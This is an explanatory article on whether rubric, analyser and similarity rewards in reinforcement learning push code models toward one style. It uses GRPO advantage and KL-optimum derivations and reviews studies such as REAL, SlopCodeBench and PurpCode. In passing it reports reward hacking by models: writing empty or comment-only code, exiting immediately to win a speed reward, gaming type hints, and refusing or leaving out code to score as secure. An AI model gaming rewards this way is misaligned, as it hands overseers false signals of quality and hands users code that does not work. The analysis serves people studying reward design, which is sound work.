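# Do rubric and code-quality rewards push language models toward one style of solution?

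## Why add quality scores to a reward that already tests the code?

Reinforcement learning for code trains a language model by trial and error. The model writes programs, a computer runs them against tests, and training makes programs like the ones that passed more likely. Passing shows only that a program behaves correctly on the tested inputs. To discourage bloated or hacky code that still passes, some developers add a quality score, which rewards readable, well-structured solutions and is separate from the reward for passing tests.

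A quality score may also favor one conventional way of writing code. If it does, training could lead a model to answer the same prompt with nearly the same program every time. Narrowing here means this loss of variety among a model's outputs for one prompt. Most of the direct evidence for template-like output comes from medical and scientific answers, so it may not apply to code.

### How a model learns from tests

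Given a bug report as a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible output. This distribution is called the policy. The training program samples several candidate fixes from the policy, runs the project's tests on each, and gives a reward of 1 to a fix that passes and 0 to one that fails. Training on automatic checks like this test-based reward is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

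GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used method for the next step, compares the candidates with each other. It gives each candidate an advantage, which is positive if the candidate's reward is above the group's average and negative if it is below. The update then makes candidates with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Many set-ups also add a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from the model it started as. The loop then repeats with new prompts for hundreds or thousands of steps.

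Two passing programs earn the same reward in this loop, whatever their quality. The model also learns nothing from a prompt when every candidate in the group passes or every candidate fails, because all of them then score exactly the average. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) designed the sampling in *Orchard*, a framework for training agents (models that work in many steps, running commands and editing files), to avoid such groups. They trained on groups of eight attempts and looked for groups in which between 37.5% and 62.5% of the attempts had passed. They argue for a further reward because tests alone do not distinguish a robust fix from a lucky one, and because a group of failures provides no signal even if some attempts found the right file and reproduced the bug.

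### What passing tests leaves out

A test suite covers only a few inputs, so a program can pass it and still give wrong answers on others. In the extreme case, the program recognises the test inputs and returns stored results. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. A band-aid fix is a related but milder problem. For example, if a report crashes because a customer record lacks a name, a patch can catch the error at the point of the crash and leave the faulty record in place. That patch passes a test that checks for crashes. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) describes related faults in patches that pass their tests, including unnecessary edits and missing handling of unusual inputs.

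Maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written pull requests (proposed changes to a project) that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, according to *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. That estimate allows for noise in the maintainers' own decisions. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects, and it counts a patch as correct if it passes the project's tests. Four developers who maintain scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest judged 296 AI-written contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and could not revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor would, so METR does not treat the result as a fundamental limit on capability. An earlier and smaller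 study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), may help explain the rejections. On 18 real tasks, agents often wrote working code that a project could not use as it stood, because of gaps in test coverage, formatting or general code quality.

Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, measured such faults directly. They gave 15 models 36 programming problems split into 196 stages. At each stage an agent had to extend its own earlier code to meet a new specification, without seeing the tests. The researchers then computed two scores:

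- Verbosity is the share of lines that either match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code or duplicate the structure of other lines.
- Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions with a cyclomatic complexity (roughly, the number of independent paths through the function) above 10. Each function counts by its complexity times the square root of its length.

Agent code had an average verbosity score of 0.44, 2.3 times the 0.19 average for 473 open-source Python repositories. Its average erosion score was 0.68, compared with 0.34 for the repositories. Only 18 of the repositories were more verbose than the average agent.

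The ratio of 2.3 may partly reflect how Orlanski and colleagues chose their 137 patterns. They drew them from verbose code they had observed, published best practice and complaints on social media, so the patterns may catch agents' habits more readily than people's. The deterioration over successive stages is harder to explain this way, because structural duplication grew by 96% while the density of pattern matches grew by only 0.3%. Some of the faults also involve taste. For example, the researchers count it as waste when a program rebuilds a list by hand where a call to `filter` would do.

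Developers can ask for cleaner code in the prompt, but this can lower the pass rate. When Orlanski and colleagues told agents to avoid verbosity and over-engineering, GPT 5.5's verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21, but the share of stages it passed also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Across the three models given this instruction, the pass rate fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points, and the code from two of them still got worse from stage to stage. A quality score in the reward changes the policy itself, so the model should write cleaner code without the instruction.

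### Four sources of a quality score

The quality score that takes the least compute comes from a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it and reports faults such as unused variables or missing type hints. A developer can get a score by counting the faults or by computing a measure like verbosity. The same code always gets the same score, but the score covers only what someone has written as a rule.

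Rubrics reach further. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, usually written for one prompt, and an LLM judge (a language model that assesses outputs) decides which criteria an output meets. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out the standard formula, though their own experiments were in medicine and science and not in code. The score of an output $y$ for a prompt $x$ is

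$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

where $k$ is the number of criteria, $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. The score is thus the fraction of the available weight that the output earns. A test-based reward is the special case with a single criterion, "passes the tests", and a weight of 1.

Gunjal and colleagues labelled each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall, with weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. They phrased pitfalls positively, so that avoiding the error earns the weight. With those weights, a short invented rubric for the missing-name bug might look like this:

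| Criterion | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The patch corrects the cause of the missing name and does not merely suppress the crash | Essential | 1.0 |
| The patch adds a test that fails on the old code | Important | 0.7 |
| The patch leaves unrelated files alone | Pitfall | 0.9 |
| New names follow the project's conventions | Optional | 0.3 |

Suppose two patches pass the project's tests, so a test-based reward scores them equally. The first swallows the error and adds no test, but it changes nothing else and follows the naming conventions. The rubric gives it 1.2 of 2.9 points, or 0.41. The second repairs the record, adds a test and stays within scope, but it uses an odd variable name. It gets 2.6 points, or 0.90.

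Writing such lists by hand for tens of thousands of prompts is impractical, so Gunjal and colleagues had a language model produce 7 to 20 criteria per prompt from a reference answer. The criteria therefore start from one particular solution. They also tried using the same generic criteria, such as conciseness, for every prompt, but this did worse than the prompt-specific rubrics. In another variant, the judge saw the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10 instead of a separate verdict on each criterion. This variant gave the strongest results overall in their medical and scientific tests, but its score is harder to break down by criterion.

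A third source is a learned reward model, a network that developers train to output a score directly. *SWE-RM* (2025) argues for using one in software engineering because good unit tests are scarce, unreliable tests mislead training, and a learned model can give a continuous score to an agent's whole run without executing anything. Learned reward models and rubrics can overlap. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, for example, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) give a generative reward model rubrics that people designed. Gunjal and colleagues warn that reward models fitted to human preferences tend to rely on superficial features such as length and formatting, which is one way a reward can come to favor a style without anybody choosing it.

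The last source is a human solution. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on bug fixes from GitHub without running any tests during training. A response in the wrong format earned −1. Any other response earned a score between 0 and 1 for the textual similarity between its patch and the one the project had merged, computed with a standard Python text-comparison routine. The resulting model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, so imitating the text of human patches did teach it to write working fixes. But the similarity score stands in for both tests and style, so a correct patch loses reward if its structure or variable names differ from the human patch's. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this may keep the model from exploring functionally equivalent alternatives. They did not measure that effect, but when they rewarded only exact matches with the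 human patch, the average reward stayed near zero to the end of training because real patches are too diverse to match.

### Who uses quality scores

Several developers have said, usually in a sentence or two, that they train for code quality. In *Introducing SWE-1.5* (2025), Cognition says it taught its coding model to write clean, maintainable code and not only code that passes tests. The company promises less verbose output, fewer unnecessary try-catch blocks (code that intercepts errors) and solutions that follow best practices. According to TestingCatalog's *Cognition launches SWE-1.5 with 950 tokens per second*, the training combined ordinary tests, rubrics and grading by agents. OpenAI (2025) wrote that reinforcement learning had trained codex-1, the model behind the first version of its Codex agent, to produce code that "closely mirrors human style and PR preferences", but the statement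 doesn't describe the reward. Cosine, a smaller vendor, made reducing slop (low-quality, high-volume code) a training goal for its model Lumen Outpost.

In Peng and colleagues' Orchard, an LLM judge reads the agent's whole run and scores it on seven dimensions. One dimension covers the fix. The other six carry 0.85 of the weight and cover how well the agent checked its own work, such as whether it wrote a test that reproduces the issue and whether it responded to a failure or submitted anyway. The judge can consult the reference patch to assess the agent's tests, but is told not to grade on an exact match with it. During training, the mean rubric score rose to 0.76, and the share of SWE-bench Verified issues solved rose from about 60% to a peak of 70.3%. The reward still included the test outcome, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from the rubric. Orchard matters for the question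 of style because its quality score mostly rewards how the agent works and gives very little weight to how its code looks.

Quality scores are also used for evaluation, which does not update a model's weights, although it can influence what developers train for. SlopCodeBench is one benchmark of this kind. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes another, FrontierCode, which was built at Cognition to test whether a maintainer would merge a model's code. Maintainers of 36 open-source repositories helped write its 150 tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. They divided the criteria into blockers, which a solution must meet to be merged, and non-blockers, such as readability and type safety. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of criteria it meets. In June 2026 the best model in the comparison, Claude Opus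 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks.

Lu and colleagues also took steps against rigid grading. Task authors had to write a second, different valid solution and check that it passed, and a language model adapts the tests when a solution uses different function names. These precautions apply to the benchmark, and Cognition's short October 2025 announcement of SWE-1.5 does not describe any comparable check on the rewards used to train that model.

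### Surface style, implementation and approach

Saying that a model's code has become uniform is vague unless we also say in what respect. For example, one way to check whether a list contains duplicates is to keep a hash set, a collection with fast lookup, of the values seen so far.

```python
def has_duplicate(items):
    seen = set()
    for x in items:
        if x in seen:
            return True
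        seen.add(x)
    return False
```

Here is the same program under other names, with type hints and a comment.

```python
def contains_repeated_value(values: list[int]) -> bool:
    """Return True if any value occurs more than once."""
    encountered = set()
    for value in values:
        if value in encountered:
            return True
        encountered.add(value)
    return False
```

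Only the surface style (names, comments, formatting and type hints) has changed. A programmer could also drop the loop and write `return len(set(items)) < len(items)`, which compares the size of the set with the length of the list. This is a different implementation of the same approach, because the control flow is new but the code still relies on a hash set. Sorting the list and comparing neighbours would be a different approach, as would comparing every pair of values with two nested loops. Sorting takes longer than the hash set on long lists. Nested loops take longer still, but they need no extra memory and work on values that a program can neither sort nor hash. All of these programs pass the same tests on a few short lists of numbers.

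Uniform names do little harm and may even help a team read its own code, but uniform approaches can lead a model to miss correct answers. Researchers often report Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs is correct, and extra samples raise it only if they differ in what they do. Wei and colleagues sampled many candidate patches per issue and used tests to pick one. Their system solved 33.6% of SWE-bench Verified with 20 candidates and 40.0% with 160, an improvement that required patches that differed in more than their names.

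Quality scores affect different levels of a solution. A rule that requires type hints affects surface style, a limit on function complexity affects implementation, and a rubric criterion that names a data structure determines the approach. A score for similarity to a human patch affects all three.

One FrontierCode task shows how a well-founded criterion can dictate how code is written. The task asks for a helper, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints warnings to the standard error stream, and for its use throughout a C++ project. For a warning of several lines, the maintainer's criteria require one call to the helper with all the lines chained to it. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently called the helper for the first line and wrote the rest straight to the error stream. The output is identical, but Lu and colleagues treat failure to chain the lines as a blocker, because the model's version depends on the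 helper and the error stream remaining the same thing, which a later change to the helper could break. This is a sound engineering reason, but a model trained on the criterion would still learn to write such warnings in one way.

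## How does a reward for quality become a reward for one style?

For a group of $G$ outputs with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, GRPO computes the advantage of output $i$ as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s_r}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $s_r$ is its standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. Dividing by it puts every group on the same scale, so a group whose rewards barely differ can produce advantages as large as those from a group whose rewards differ a lot.

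A reward for Python code from Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, shows what follows from this. It combines three scores, each between 0 and 1:

$$r = 0.2 \, r_{\text{format}} + 0.3 \, r_{\text{correct}} + 0.5 \, r_{\text{quality}}, \qquad r_{\text{quality}} = \frac{1}{1 + W}$$

The format score checks that the answer contains one well-formed block of code, and the correctness score is the share of unit tests that the program passes. $W$ is a weighted count of findings from static analysers. A low-severity finding adds 1.0 to $W$, a medium one 2.5 and a critical one 10. The analysers flag security holes such as shell injection, but also unused imports, missing docstrings and missing type annotations. The first low-severity finding halves the quality score, and each later one lowers it by less.

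### Four correct programs

Suppose the model writes four programs for one prompt. All four are well formed and pass every test, and they differ only in their analyser findings.

| Program | $W$ | Quality score | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | +1.67 |
| B | 1 | 0.500 | 0.750 | −0.33 |
| C | 1 | 0.500 | 0.750 | −0.33 |
| D | 2 | 0.333 | 0.667 | −1.00 |

The mean reward is 0.792 and the standard deviation is 0.125. (Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which shrinks all four advantages by 13%.) A test-based reward alone would cause no update here, so the update comes entirely from the quality score, and its direction depends only on the analyser findings. If B lacks a type annotation that A has, the update makes annotated code more likely and B less likely, although B is correct.

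### Why a smaller weight may not help

A developer who worries about this might reduce the weight on quality. In a group where every program passes, that changes nothing. Write the reward as $r_i = c + w q_i$, where $q_i$ is the quality score, $w$ is its weight and $c$ is the part that all the programs share. The mean is then $c + w\bar{q}$ and the standard deviation is $w s_q$, where $\bar{q}$ and $s_q$ are the mean and standard deviation of the quality scores. The weight cancels:

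$$A_i = \frac{w(q_i - \bar{q})}{w s_q} = \frac{q_i - \bar{q}}{s_q}$$

If the weight were 0.01 instead of 0.5, the four rewards above would all lie within 0.007 of each other, but the advantages would still be +1.67, −0.33, −0.33 and −1.00. *The Overthinker's DIET* (2025) derived this cancellation for penalties on long answers, and Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, derived it for scores that rank a model's reasoning in mathematics. Gwak and Ritter note that the weight matters again once the spread in rewards gets close to the tiny constant that implementations add to the denominator, which is one millionth in theirs.

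In the extreme case of a group of two programs, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards (*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, 2026). The better program therefore gets the same advantage whether its reward is higher by 0.5 or by 0.001.

How much this matters depends on how often every program in a group passes. In *CONCUR*, Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on a mixture of mathematics, code, instruction following and writing, with an added reward for short answers. Near the end of training, all the answers were correct in 16% of the mathematics groups that contributed to the update. Their training method, GDPO, normalises each reward separately before adding them. They calculate that if eight answers are all correct and one scores 0.01 lower on length, that answer gets a score of −2.47, which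 is lower than the −1.87 for a wrong answer in a group that is half wrong. When they dropped the added rewards, the model's mathematics score rose by 7.9 points and its code score also rose, but its writing score fell by 5.3. The experiment shows that a secondary reward can have a large effect, although it tested length rather than style, and groups of all-correct answers probably explain only part of the change.

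The weight on quality cancels exactly only when correctness does not vary within the group. If some programs fail, their low rewards widen the spread, and the weight matters again. According to *The Overthinker's DIET*, the wider spread dampens the secondary score most when about half the answers are correct. Peng and colleagues' Orchard looks for groups with roughly that mix, so its sampling should avoid most of the problem.

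Some variants of GRPO leave out the division. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed one called Dr. GRPO, because the division gives too much weight to prompts that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Its advantage is $r_i$ minus the mean. For the four programs this gives +0.208, −0.042, −0.042 and −0.125, and cutting the weight on quality from 0.5 to 0.01 makes all four fifty times smaller. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that another variant, RLOO, differs from Dr. GRPO only by a constant factor.

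There is some evidence that the division itself reduces variety. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing it made answers to open-ended prompts both better and more varied. Those rewards came from a learned reward model, whose scores are noisy, and the division magnifies noise along with real differences. In mathematics, where the reward was 0 or 1, removing the division made little difference. An LLM judge that scores code on a fine scale would probably behave more like the learned reward model than the 0-or-1 reward.

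### When clean code outranks working code

In groups where some programs fail, the same reward can rank a failing program above a correct one. A program with no findings that fails every test earns 0.2 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.7, while a program that passes every test but has two low-severity findings earns 0.667. Under these weights, any correct program with $W$ above 1.5 scores below the failing program with no findings. A single medium-severity finding is enough to raise $W$ above 1.5.

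The error carries over into the update. If a group contains those two programs plus a clean correct one (reward 1.0) and a failing one with two findings (0.367), the mean reward is 0.683. The correct program with two findings then gets an advantage of −0.07, and the clean failing one gets +0.07. *GDEPO* (2026) proves more generally that a correct output can receive a negative advantage when a reward combines correctness with other scores.

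These advantages are small, and the clean correct program in the same group gets +1.41, so a model that can write such programs should still learn to write them. Two of the three models that Robeyns and Aitchison trained passed at least as many tests with the quality score as without it. The danger is greater when the secondary reward is much easier to earn than the main one. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) added a reward for fast code to program-synthesis training, and models learned to write programs that exit immediately without solving the problem. Across their experiments, a lower weight on the secondary reward delayed this kind of collapse but did not prevent it, and a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another.

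A common remedy is to give credit for quality only to programs that pass the tests. In their survey of reward design for code, *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) recommend this for preference-based scores. *GDPO* (2026) found that, in mathematics, putting a similar condition on a length reward relaxed the pressure for short answers more than lowering the reward's weight did. With the condition in place, the clean program that fails every test would earn 0.2 and rank below every correct one. But the four-program group would not change, because all of its programs pass, so the pressure on style would stay the same.

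### Where training would settle

A KL penalty should protect some variety. With the penalty, training maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from the starting model $\pi_0$. The best policy under this objective has a simple form, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation. Differentiate the objective with respect to the probability of each output $y$, with a multiplier $\lambda$ to make the probabilities sum to one, and set the result to zero:

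$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Since $\lambda$ is the same for every output, solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y) \, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The best policy therefore multiplies each of the starting model's output probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. The ratio of two outputs' probabilities becomes the starting ratio times $\exp(\Delta r/\beta)$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in their rewards.

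Suppose the starting model uses two styles equally often, and one gets 0.1 more reward than the other. At $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is $e^1$, or about 2.7, and the split becomes 73 to 27. At $\beta = 0.001$ it is $e^{100}$, and the favoured style is more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use the same example in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* and describe 0.001 as a common setting. Robeyns and Aitchison also chose 0.001. In their setup, one low-severity finding lowers the reward of an otherwise clean program by 0.25, more than twice the gap in this example.

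The starting model's tendency to use one style can offset a difference in reward, but only if $\beta$ is large enough. At $\beta = 0.1$, the lower-scoring style would end up as common as the other if the starting model used it 2.7 times as often. At $\beta = 0.001$, no realistic tendency would be strong enough.

The formula is only a guide to what GRPO does. It assumes that training uses the raw rewards, but GRPO divides them by their standard deviation, which enlarges small differences. In the four-program group, this multiplies each difference by eight, which has about the same effect as making $\beta$ eight times smaller. GRPO's usual estimate of the penalty may also in effect measure the divergence in the opposite direction, as GX-Chen and colleagues note. The optimum then has a different formula, and the two styles would split 71 to 29 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 99.5 to 0.5 at $\beta = 0.001$.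 The split at $\beta = 0.001$ is far less extreme than $10^{43}$ to one, but a user would still almost never see the second style.

### What happens when rewards tie

If two outputs earn the same reward, their exponential factors are equal and the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was at the start, whatever the value of $\beta$. So at its optimum, a test-based reward with a KL penalty does not favour one correct program over another. Adding a quality score changes the ratio if it gives the two programs different rewards.

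How much a quality reward narrows style depends on how many solutions share the top score. Under Robeyns and Aitchison's reward, all correct programs without quality findings score 1.0, so the optimum makes these programs more likely as a group but keeps their relative proportions from the starting model. A pass mark for quality would make this group larger. Wei and colleagues scored similarity to a human patch, so only one text per prompt can get the top score.

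Training can lose variety even among tied outputs, because it learns only from what the model happens to sample. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a simplified model in which training adjusts one number per outcome and there is no KL term. The ratio of two probabilities then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

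where $a_i$ is the outcome's reward minus the average. Say that 60% of a model's programs use one correct solution, 30% use another and 10% fail. The average reward is 0.9, so both solutions have $a = 0.1$, and the right-hand side is 0.06 − 0.03 = 0.03. The more common solution pulls further ahead, although the two earn the same reward.

*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified form of GRPO without a KL penalty ends up with a single option, even when several are equally good. It also proves that REINFORCE, a simpler method, keeps equally good options in their original proportions if it includes the penalty. Whether a real run drifts toward one option therefore depends partly on the penalty, which is often weak and which Liu and colleagues drop entirely. The loss of the other options is also hard to reverse. According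 to *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026), as a solution becomes rare, it appears in fewer samples and contributes less to the updates. The paper reports this kind of narrowing in trained models, including on Python tasks.

Sampling can also keep training from reaching the optimum. A style that the starting model uses 1% of the time appears in only about 8% of groups of eight samples, and a group without it cannot directly make it more likely. Training also stops after a limited number of steps, so a real model will usually keep more variety than the formula predicts at a small $\beta$.

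### From surface style to approach

The mathematics is the same whether the favoured style is better, worse or merely different. If the reward penalises shell-injection risks, a model that stops writing such code has improved, and the lost variety doesn't matter. A model penalised for leaving docstrings off three-line functions has instead learned a convention. Finding out whether the code got better requires human judgement or later tests.

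The derivation also doesn't show whether the range of algorithms narrows along with the surface style. Most analyser findings don't depend directly on the algorithm, since a program can lack type hints whether it sorts a list or builds a hash set. But GRPO applies a program's advantage to every token (word or fragment of a word) in it. If program A has type hints and happens to use a hash set, the update makes both more likely. When neatness and algorithm are unrelated, these boosts to particular algorithms should roughly cancel over many groups, apart from the drift that can affect tied outputs.

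A quality score can favour one style of solution if code analysers tend to flag the alternatives more often. Robeyns and Aitchison's analysers check for data structures that grow inside a loop. This check could lower the score of a duplicate finder that adds each value to a set as it goes, but not one that sorts the list first. The score would then favour sorting, which is slower on long lists, even though nobody meant to reward a particular algorithm.

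## What happened when static analysers supplied the reward?

Robeyns and Aitchison trained each of three small open models twice with GRPO, once with the analyser score in the reward and once without it. Standard benchmarks were of little use because short algorithmic puzzles leave little room for faults such as careless error handling, so they had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 200 Python problems. Each problem came with a poor program to improve, a better solution and a set of tests.

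On held-out problems, the quality score rose for all three models, while the share of tests passed rose for two and fell for the third.

| Model | Quality without the score | Quality with it | Tests passed without the score | Tests passed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 | 0.878 | 0.567 | 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 | 0.894 | 0.601 | 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 | 0.864 | 0.305 | 0.217 |

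One low-severity finding halves a program's score. If every Qwen program had either one such finding or none at all, the rise from 0.766 to 0.878 would mean that the share of programs with no findings grew from 53% to 76%.

Robeyns and Aitchison conclude that correctness did not fall, but OLMo's pass rate dropped by more than a quarter. OLMo was the weakest of the three models and passed few tests to begin with, so clean code may have been the easier part of the reward for it to earn. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures, and a change as small as Llama's gain of 0.008 may be due to chance.

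As a check for reward hacking, expert annotators compared pairs of solutions from the two versions of Qwen, unlabelled and in random order, and chose the one of higher quality. They chose the quality-trained version in 78.6% of 159 comparisons (95% confidence interval 71.6% to 84.3%). This is good evidence that the analyser score tracked something people value. But the quality-trained Qwen also passed more tests, so the annotators may partly have been choosing correct code. They rated only Qwen, the model with the largest gains, and not OLMo. Comparing one pair at a time also can't show whether a model's programs have become more alike.

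### Improvement or house style?

One printed pair of programs adds up the numbers at the Fibonacci positions of a list. Both use the same approach, collecting the positions in a set and then summing the values there. The program from the model trained without the quality score imports the `math` module without using it and catches an error for positions beyond the end of the list. The program from the quality-trained model does neither. It also has type hints, returns 0 at once for an empty list and calls `sum` instead of using a loop to add the values.

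Dropping the import and the error handling is an improvement. The program only collects positions below the list's length, so the error could never occur. The type hints are more a matter of house style, since they help in a large project but add little to a ten-line function. Robeyns and Aitchison say the early return simplifies the code after it, but the function would return 0 for an empty list even without that check.

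The paper prints three more pairs. Across all four pairs, only two of the quality-trained programs have type hints and none has a docstring, although the analysers flag missing docstrings. The Fibonacci program still builds a set inside a loop, which the analysers' check for growing data structures could have discouraged. Four chosen examples are weak evidence, but in these, training did not consistently impose even surface conventions.

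Some of the quality-trained code scores better than it should. One function is annotated as returning an integer but returns the text "Overflow" when a product gets too large. A wrong type hint is worse than none, because other programmers may rely on it. Another function computes a hash of its input and never uses the result. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) includes type-hint gaming and comment flooding among 54 kinds of reward hack. Qwen's wrong hint is probably a mistake rather than an exploit, since the analysers include a type checker that looks for incorrect return types.

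Even people find it hard to tell good practice from gaming. Deshpande and colleagues had three software engineers review synthetic examples of reward hacks. They rejected more of the examples in subjective categories, such as complexity gaming, in which an agent reshapes a solution to get past a complexity threshold.

### When clean code is the whole reward

*Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes early experiments that rewarded quality alone. The model learned to produce empty code or only comments, which gave the analyser no faults to find.

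The REAL framework averages two scores. The quality score is 1 if the static analysis finds no fault and 0 otherwise. The correctness score is the share of unit tests passed. A program that does not run gets −1, and only a program that is both clean and correct earns 1. If the two scores count equally, an empty program that runs earns 0.5, and so does a fully correct program with one missing type hint. Counting the quality score only when the program is correct would break this tie. Posterior-GRPO, which Masud and colleagues describe, applies the same condition to a preference score.

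Yao and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Coder models of three sizes with each score alone and with both. For maintainability they used 519 test problems and the type checker MyPy, which counts a missing return type as a fault. These are the results for the smallest and largest models:

| Model size | Reward | Passes tests | Passes type checker | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | No training | 19.7% | 21.8% | 5.0% |
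| 0.5 billion | Tests only | 25.1% | 17.3% | 7.5% |
| 0.5 billion | Quality only | 4.4% | 99.8% | 4.4% |
| 0.5 billion | Both | 30.6% | 95.6% | 29.1% |
| 7 billion | No training | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| 7 billion | Tests only | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| 7 billion | Quality only | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| 7 billion | Both | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

The collapse was severe only in the small model. With the quality reward alone, nearly all of its programs satisfied the type checker, but fewer than one in twenty solved the problem. The larger model lost 2.5 percentage points of correctness relative to its untrained version. It may rarely have written empty programs before training, which would have left few to reinforce.

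When trained on both tests and the quality score, the larger model passed as many tests as it did when trained on tests alone, and the share of programs that satisfied the MyPy type checker rose from 15% to 92%. But MyPy supplied both the reward and the grade, so the increase shows that the model learned to satisfy MyPy, not that people would find the code easier to maintain.

REAL's security checks favour conventional code more directly. Yao and colleagues designed them to catch as many weaknesses as possible, whereas other tools put more weight on avoiding false alarms. They say this design guides the model toward code that is easier to reason about. A secure program written in an unusual way can score 0 because the analysis can't confirm that it is secure.

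The database tasks show why a developer might accept that pressure. The danger in these tasks is SQL injection, in which an attacker types part of a database command into an input field and the program runs it. With the test-based reward alone, the share of the 7-billion-parameter model's programs that passed the injection check fell from 88% to 6%. With both scores, it rose to 100%. So the test-based reward also strongly affected how the model wrote its queries. Yao and colleagues do not explain the fall, but queries that paste user input straight into the command may be easier to get working.

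The REAL paper also shows how one solution by the smallest model changed during training with both scores. At first the program pasted user input into the query. Later it passed the input separately, which prevents injection, and finally it also converted prices to numbers before using them. The quality score levelled off earlier in training than the test score. Because REAL's quality score is pass/fail, it stops distinguishing between programs once they all pass, so its pressure on style should fade then.

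A model can also avoid faults by declining to write code. *PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) trained models to write secure Python and refuse malicious requests, using an analyser to judge the code. An answer without code always counted as secure, so the models learned to leave code out. The researchers then gave the full reward of 1 only to answers with secure code, and 0.8 to refusals without code. Refusals still earned a reward because some requests should be refused, and because refusing is better than writing vulnerable code.

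This change weakens the incentive to refuse but doesn't always reverse it. GRPO reinforces a refusal whenever the group's average reward is below 0.8. If a group contains one secure program, one refusal and two vulnerable programs, the average is 0.45 and the refusal gets an advantage of +0.77. Training discourages refusals only when secure programs outnumber vulnerable ones by more than four to one. The researchers also trained on ordinary coding tasks and harmless security questions, and their finished model refused harmless requests less often than before.

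*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a systematic review of 628 studies, cites REAL and a 2026 paper by Skopin and Kotelnikov as evidence that analyser-only rewards pull models toward short or empty code. But this doesn't always happen. In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion language models, which refine a whole program over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. When the only reward was a score from the Python analyser Pylint, the model DiffuCoder reached 67.1% on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks, compared with 53.9% with a test-based reward.

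Most of that difference probably has little to do with code quality. A model trained with a reward that only checked whether the answer contained extractable code reached 65.2%. The test-based reward was weak because nearly all programs failed, leaving the model little to learn from. On two other benchmarks, the Pylint reward led the test-based one by less than a point, and a second model, Dream-Coder, benefited less. Pylint also reports errors that can break a program, such as undefined names, so its score partly measures correctness.

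### Fewer findings, or better code?

Kadam notes that other studies share a problem with Yao and colleagues' work: they grade a model with the tool that trained it. Only 70 of the 628 studies Kadam examined measured any quality besides the one they set out to improve, such as the effect of a security method on readability. Of the 124 studies that trained models, 114 measured correctness but only 15 measured a quality other than their target. A language model extracted these data and Kadam reviewed its decisions, so the counts may contain errors, but the gap is large.

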